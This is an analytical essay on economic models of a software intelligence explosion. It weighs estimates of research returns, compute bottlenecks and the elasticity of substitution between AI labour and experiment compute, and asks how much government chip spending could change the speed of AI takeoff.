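Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold, but software progress speeds up much less. Five AI researchers surveyed by Forethought gave answers that imply a 10-fold speed-up when asked about the total effect, and a 28-fold speed-up when asked about its sources separately. A simple economic calculation gives 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI will already have made some of the easier improvements.

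They assume that software can improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. The first two to six would make AI training as efficient as human learning. They estimate that a human uses about 10²⁴ FLOP to learn over 30 years, and they assume that training the AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP. The other four to ten come from guesses about how far human learning is from optimal. As software approaches its limit, *r* falls steadily to zero.

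They measure the result in years of ordinary AI progress, half of which they attribute to software and half to compute. At least three years of progress happen within one year in 57% of simulations, and at least ten in 18%. For the same amounts of progress within four months, the figures are 41% and 12%. Allowing time to retrain each new generation of AI hardly changes these results. If AI speeds up research gradually beforehand, the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rises from 18% to 32%, though this version also uses more aggressive values for *r* and the distance to the limit.

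With every input at its median, their published formula gives a less explosive result than the name suggests. Software doubles every 11 days at first. The doubling time falls to just under 10 days after eight doublings and then lengthens, because *r* has dropped below 1. Software still doubles about 26 times in the first year, equal to a little over three years of ordinary progress, but nearly all of the speed comes from the initial eightfold boost, to which the feedback loop adds at most 16%.

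Davidson and Houlden hold compute fixed, but their equation implies that extra chips would still speed up a software intelligence explosion if they were ready on the first day. With their median values, doubling the number of AI researchers and doubling the compute for experiments each speed up progress by a factor of 2^0.3. A company that doubled all its chips on the first day would double both, so it would progress 1.5 times as fast throughout and complete the first year's 26 doublings in 7.9 months. A tenfold jump would cut that time to three months, and a 29% increase, the size of an Apollo-scale programme, would cut it to 10.3 months.

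### What two papers from 2026 add

Eth and Davidson start from full automation. Two more recent papers use data from the period when AI does only part of the research.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe AI progress as a loop with three links. Research improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI increases research effort. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. Progress can sustain its own acceleration if the product of the three exceeds 1:

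return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and put its response to algorithms at about 6.5. Acceleration can then sustain itself if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

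Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by comparing two Anthropic models that are 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff had reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which the researchers think is very likely too high. Even if the report were true, each point would have added only 9% to productivity, and the product of the three links would be a little under 0.6.

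This is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may add more per point. The calculation also predates METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. However, AI can speed up research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a broad definition of "recursive self-improvement" that also covers cases in which AI only multiplies the speed of progress or the gains soon fizzle out.

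Cunningham and colleagues also add loops in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable. If the research loop has a strength of 0.6, these loops would have to supply the other 0.4 to reach a total of 1. A one-time public programme would not help close that gap, because it raises the amount of compute without changing how strongly each link responds. Similarly, *r* in the simple law does not depend on *C*, so a jump in *C* cannot push *r* past 1. A government that enlarged its AI budget every time AI improved would add another loop, but it would work only as fast as suppliers could deliver chips.

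Tadepalli objects to treating research as a single quantity, since this implies that enough first-year students could replace one brilliant researcher. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do only some research tasks, and progress has two dimensions. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of compute. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both:

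*r*_E = *λη* / *β* > 1  and  *r*_C = *λμ* / ((1 − *σ*)*β*) > 1

Here *η* is how fast efficiency rises as AI technology advances, *μ* is how fast the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Human researchers remain the bottleneck if efficiency rises but the share of human-only tasks doesn't shrink. If that share shrinks without a rise in efficiency, the same number of AI researchers is spread over more tasks.

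Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research staff, both in log points a year:

*r*_E = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

To estimate the returns for capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests. If AI research tasks have the same distribution, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that remains for humans. This gives an estimate of 3.45. The 95% intervals are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability.

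Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. In those cases, the model's long-run behaviour follows the simple law, and more chips speed up progress by supplying more AI researchers. In the remaining 20%, human researchers eventually determine the pace of progress, so spending on chips to run AI researchers stops mattering even though there is no explosion. This result doesn't cover spending on training or experiments, which the model leaves out.

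The result is also sensitive to small changes in efficiency returns. Lowering them by about 6% from the central estimate would rule out an explosion, and estimates of efficiency growth differ by far more than that. Three of Tadepalli's four sources give 0.92 to 1.17 log points a year. The fourth gives 0.09 because it counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale of compute. Using only the fourth estimate would put *r*_E at about 0.1.

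### The conditions for near-irrelevance

Extra spending barely affects the rest of takeoff when *r* stays above 1 until AI reaches the milestone in question, a compute shortage does not hold back research, and obtaining chips would take longer than the time left.

Adding a delay to the simple law makes the last condition precise. If chips arrive *d* months after full automation and the explosion would otherwise take *T* months, a jump of size *m* saves

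(*T* − *d*) × (1 − *m*^(−*λ*))

months, or nothing if *d* exceeds *T*. In the example with *r* = 1.2, *T* is 14.4 months. A data centre that opened after a year and doubled the company's compute would save less than a month, and one that multiplied it by ten would save 1.8 months. Existing chips that doubled its compute after one month would save 4.6.

*r* may start above 1, but the median estimate is only slightly higher than that. In Davidson and Houlden's model, *r* drops below 1 once software has covered a fraction 1 − 1/*r*₀ of the distance to its limit, measured in orders of magnitude, where *r*₀ is the initial value of *r*. That fraction is one sixth if *r* starts at 1.2 and one half if it starts at 2. Davidson and Houlden assume that *r* declines steadily, but they say this could easily be wrong in either direction. If *r* did not fall much until software was close to its limit, an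 explosion would go much further.

Spending also still matters when *r* is only slightly above 1. If *r* is 1.05 and software initially doubles in a month, *T* is more than four years. A data centre that opened after a year and doubled compute would then cut 13 months from the time needed to reach the highest software levels. At that initial speed, *r* would have to exceed 1.25 for the whole explosion to fit into a year. If software initially doubled every 11 days, an *r* of 1.08 would be enough.

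However, spending can be irrelevant to a nearby milestone even when *r* is below 1. With *r* = 0.95 and software doubling in a month, a thousandfold improvement takes 11 months, so a data centre that opens after a year comes too late to help. In such a case, whether spending matters depends on how much research speeds up when AI takes it over.

**Does compute hold back research?** AI labour is the only input in the simple law, but Davidson and Houlden give half the weight to AI labour and half to experiment compute. Their values for *λ* and *β* would give an *r* of 2.4 if labour were the only input, so including compute halves their estimate. They also assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, so more AI labour can always make up for a lack of experiments, though less and less efficiently. If the true elasticity is much lower, the supply of chips determines how fast research goes, however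 many AI researchers there are.

Forethought's report suggests that AI researchers could save compute by finding errors before running an experiment, stopping it as soon as the result was clear, and testing ideas on small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. These are reasons to expect a fixed stock of chips to support more research than it does today, but nobody has yet tested this with abundant AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues report that the existing attempt to measure how well labour can replace experiment compute was inconclusive.

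The condition most likely to hold for new construction is that the time left is shorter than the wait for chips. The largest new data centres take at least a year to build, and in more than half of Davidson and Houlden's simulations AI makes at least three years' worth of progress in one year. A government that waited for full automation before ordering new data centres would probably miss most of that progress.

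The condition does not hold for existing chips, which a government could redirect within months, or for chips that companies had already ordered. Even without a rise in state spending, the 14.4-month explosion would take 9.6 months if compute kept growing fivefold a year. Doubling compute on the first day would then save another two and a half months, about half as much as it would if compute were otherwise fixed.

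### What earlier spending still decides

A tenfold jump in spending well before full automation can start an explosion 10 to 17 months sooner and change how long it lasts. Suppose that AI takes over research at a fixed level of effective compute. If algorithmic progress does not respond to the jump, the company reaches that level 9.7 months sooner, with 2.7 times as many chips as it would otherwise have had at that point and correspondingly less efficient software. It can run the same number of AI researchers, but they have more easy improvements left to find, so in the example with *r* = 1.2 the explosion takes 8.7 months instead of 14.4. If algorithmic progress responds fully, the explosion starts 17 months sooner, with the same chips and software as without the jump, and still takes 14.4 months.

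If full automation requires an idea no one has had yet, as Kokotajlo thinks possible, all the extra chips will be available to run AI researchers once someone has it. Davidson and Houlden estimate that 10²¹ operations per second, roughly what a million H100s can do at full speed, would run the equivalent of a million human researchers, so twice as many chips would run the equivalent of two million.

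The gain is smaller if the company uses its extra compute to train a larger model, which takes more compute to run. Under the scaling rule in Forethought's report, a company with four times the training compute should build a model twice as large. It could then run only twice as many copies on four times the chips, although each copy would be more capable. Forethought estimates that the compute used to train a leading model in early 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this number would reach many millions within a few years.

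The stock of chips at the start also affects which project finishes first. Suppose two companies automate their research on the same day with equally good software, and *r* is 1.2. If one has twice as much compute, it can do in 9.5 months what takes the other 14.4 months. A national project that had already pooled four to five times as much compute as the largest company would need about six months.

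## When compute remains the bottleneck

A software explosion requires AI researchers to keep making progress with a limited number of experiments. Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a month. A thousand times as many researchers would choose those experiments better, catch more mistakes beforehand and learn more from the results. But once every experiment is about as well chosen as it can be, more researchers add almost nothing. Progress then slows, because each further improvement takes more experiments to find.

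How soon this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between cognitive labour and experiment compute. (In Tadepalli's model, σ instead describes how easily one research task can replace another.)

### Labour and compute in one formula

Economists often combine two inputs in a constant-elasticity function. If *K* is experiment compute and *L* is cognitive labour, research effort is

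*F* = (*γ* × *K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − *γ*) × *L*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where *γ* is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*). When σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. When σ is 1 or more, it has none.

In the table below, labour and experiment compute both start at 1 and have equal weight. AI multiplies labour by 100, and a government then multiplies experiment compute by 10. The last column shows what the same increase in compute would have added without the AI labour.

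| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10 times the compute as well | Gain from the compute | Gain from the compute without AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 10.8 | 10-fold | 1.08-fold |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 24 | 6.5-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 2 | 30 | 43 | 1.4-fold | 4.3-fold |

Automation makes extra experiment compute more valuable if σ is below 1 and less valuable if σ is above 1. When σ is near zero and AI labour is plentiful, a spending jump that buys ten times the compute allows ten times the research. If compute otherwise grows fivefold a year, such a jump can bring distant milestones forward by up to 17 months, as it could before automation.

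Chips also run the AI researchers. A company that used ten times as many chips for both purposes would have ten times as much of each input, so its research effort would rise tenfold whatever σ was. σ determines whether better software can do the same job as more chips. Suppose new software let the company run ten times as many AI researchers on its existing chips, starting from the 100-fold level in the table. Research effort would rise 8.8-fold at σ = 2 but would hardly change at σ = 0.1.

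### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from what AI companies had bought. If companies buy much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, the two are good substitutes. A company that minimises its costs should follow the rule

ln(*K* / *H*) = constant + σ × ln(*w* / *r*)

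where *H* is the number of staff, *w* the wage and *r* the price of compute. The slope of this line is σ.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took wages from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites, and compute prices from cloud rental prices for the chips each company probably used. They estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

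They then replaced one input, experiment compute, with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, because an idea for a very large model may need a large experiment to test it. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by the compute used for training. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

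Whether labour seems able to replace compute depends on how compute is measured. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Measured in operations, compute was becoming much cheaper, so companies must have been buying it in place of labour. But training runs grew faster than the price of an operation fell, so near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to staff. Measured in those experiments, compute took a larger share of budgets even as its price rose, so companies probably could not replace it with labour.

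Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute over time, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which helps explain its nearly perfect fit (R² = 0.98). They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

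The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, and compute eventually limits research when σ is below 1. Whitfill and Wu nonetheless describe the results of their alternative tests as qualitatively similar.

In the version with near-frontier experiments, public spending could give a company ten times as many chips without speeding up its research. If the company makes its training runs ten times larger and uses ten times as much compute for experiments, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. Its AI still improves because the training run is larger, but at present growth rates the tenfold jump would save 9.7 months instead of 17. To speed up research, the company would have to keep its training runs at their old size and use the new chips for experiments.

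### How fast research could go on a fixed stock of chips

Before Whitfill and Wu's study, researchers at Epoch AI had used a value of σ from manufacturing, where one estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American factories is 0.7. They argued that if AI research were similar, a software explosion would stop before efficiency had risen tenfold.

In his reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson calculated how fast AI software could improve if companies had unlimited AI labour but no additional compute. If labour and compute have equal weights, the maximum speed is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times the present speed, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between them.

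| σ | Maximum speed of software progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the present speed |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Davidson finds it implausible that the maximum is below 10 and doubts that it is below 30. Abundant AI labour could optimise every part of the software and get more out of each experiment, while a washing machine factory has no comparable ways to save on machinery. He therefore thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

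He also gives reasons to distrust the manufacturing figures. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Factories also take years to reorganise around cheap labour, while AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

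Davidson argues against the idea that near-frontier experiments limit progress. The world could run far fewer of them in 2025 than ten years earlier, because training runs had grown much faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but it is weaker for the leading companies, because they increased their share of the world's chips and hired many more researchers over the same period.

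Even a high maximum speed may not last, because new ideas get harder to find. If σ is 0.83 and software normally doubles in efficiency every six months, a company that suddenly has unlimited AI researchers achieves the first doubling in less than six days. The rate at which ideas get harder to find, *β*, determines how quickly the pace then falls. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an average *β* of 1.01 from three areas of AI research. At that value, each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before. Software becomes 32 times as efficient in just under six months, after which the next doubling again takes six months.

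If a government multiplied the company's compute by ten at that point, and research sped up in proportion, the next doubling would take 18 days. Software would improve about tenfold over the next five and a half months before the pace fell back. In this scenario, public money matters most after AI has automated research, because by then AI labour has achieved all it can with the old chips.

Davidson estimated a 10 to 40% chance of a large software explosion, meaning that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

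Even σ = 1, which sets no maximum speed of progress, does not guarantee an explosion. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute has about two-thirds of the weight in OpenAI's research. With compute fixed, AI labour can act only through the remaining third, which divides the returns to software research by three. Their central estimate of these returns for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, below the 1 needed for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden's median is higher partly because they give compute half the weight rather than two-thirds.

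### Do small experiments find the best algorithms?

AI researchers need less compute if small experiments can tell them what will work in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested this for past innovations by removing them from small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Together they raised training efficiency less than tenfold, whereas an earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for language models between 2012 and 2023.

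The most important change was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times the efficiency of an LSTM at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, and got a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data, which also helps more in large runs, added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain the researchers could reconstruct.

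This suggests that companies would have made much less algorithmic progress if their compute had not grown. A company with a fixed stock of chips might neither recognise the best new algorithms nor benefit much from them. But the Transformer was clearly better even in the small tests, so researchers limited to small experiments would still have chosen it, though they would have underestimated how good it was. Gundlach and colleagues point out that other algorithms could be worse at small scale and better at large scale, and these researchers would miss those.

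The factor of 352 depends on extrapolating a long way from very small models. The study also ends in 2023, before companies made heavy use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what dependence on scale could mean after automation. If *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute, suppose that

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

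Better algorithms raise capability only until *A* reaches *T*, after which it stays at *T*² until compute grows. If algorithms were already far ahead of compute, a tenfold jump in spending would raise capability a hundredfold, because the larger training run would also make better use of those algorithms. In the usual formula, *A* × *T*, the same jump raises capability only tenfold.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more optimistic explanation of the historical pattern. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look instead for algorithms suited to the chips they had.

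OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This is further evidence that experiments are not its main bottleneck, because a company limited mainly by experiments would be reluctant to move so much compute to AI labour. However, the share may have started close to zero, in which case OpenAI may have moved little compute.

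Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They conclude that a software explosion is probably impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether this is necessary.

Some delays would remain even with plenty of chips. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Neither more AI labour nor more public money removes that wait, though improving an existing model instead of training a new one may shorten it.

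### Chip design, chip plants and robots

If software progress stalls for lack of compute, AI can still help produce more compute. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill) distinguishes three feedback loops: AI can improve its own software, design better chips, and help produce more chips. The third loop eventually involves robots that build and run chip plants, power stations and the factories that supply them.

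The returns to chip research look high, at about 5.2 in the data behind Davidson's takeoff model, compared with a median estimate of 1.2 for software. AI researchers who had run out of experiments might therefore achieve more by designing chips. But a new design adds no compute until a plant makes the chips, and new plants take years to reach full production.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains why such delays matter. Its author, Toby Ord, uses "generation time" to mean the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle. Progress can approach infinite speed within a finite period only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. Developers can use a better algorithm almost immediately, though training runs and experiments eventually set a minimum generation time. A loop that includes building a factory cannot run faster than construction allows. It can still produce rapid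 growth, but over years instead of months.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one economic model. Better technology in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Infinite growth means the model no longer applies, but the result suggests that modest automation outside software could be enough for explosive growth. The delay also gives a government time to order chip plants after software research is automated and have them built.

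Doubling capacity saves one doubling time, so public money could save much more time in a slow loop than in a fast one. A doubling would save a month for software that doubles every month and a year for an automated chip industry that doubles every year. An Apollo-sized programme would add 29% to current investment. If the chip industry's capacity rose by the same proportion, that would save about 4.4 months, compared with 11 days for the software.

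AI also makes each publicly funded plant more productive by designing better chips. A plant that opens in 2030 can make the best chips available in 2030. If those chips do four times as much computation with the same amount of silicon because of AI's design work, the plant supplies four times as much compute as its planners expected.

If a compute shortage slowed software progress in 2028, plants that a government had started to fund in January 2027 could largely determine how fast AI improved in the early 2030s. Without a shortage, AI might pass the final milestone before the plants opened. Private investors would notice a shortage too, so public plants would make the most difference if companies could not finance enough plants themselves.

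### Measuring how far labour can replace compute

Nobody has ever seen rapid algorithmic progress while compute stood still, which supports the view that compute will be a bottleneck. But the recent speed-up at Anthropic is evidence against a σ very close to zero at today's ratio of labour to compute, though it does not show what would happen with a thousand times as much labour.

Ho and Whitfill argue that we would learn more from experiments than from further analysis of historical data. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each researcher discovers. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary labour, and suggest using AI labour to keep the cost down. An even cheaper method is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

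With equal weights in the formula, doubling labour raises research effort by 8% if σ is 0.1, by 40% if it is 0.83 and by 41% if it is 1. A survey about doubling labour could therefore be used to detect a severe bottleneck, but not to distinguish σ = 0.83 from σ = 1. The difference is clearer with larger increases. With 100 times the labour, effort rises 6-fold at σ = 0.83 and 10-fold at σ = 1. With a million times the labour, it rises 24-fold and 1,000-fold respectively. A useful test would give some teams at least 100 times as much AI labour as others, and all teams the same compute for experiments.

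A second test would show whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. Researchers could rank new algorithms in small training runs, then check the ranking in runs 100 and 10,000 times larger. If the ranking held, AI researchers could do most of their work on a small part of a company's chips. If it often changed, they would need experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs, and the larger chip supply would speed up research only if companies did not use it all for larger training runs. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that few organisations have enough compute for tests at the largest scale.

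Governments could obtain some of the missing data without running experiments. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending among human staff, compute for experiments and compute to run AI researchers. With several years of these figures, modelers could replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute.
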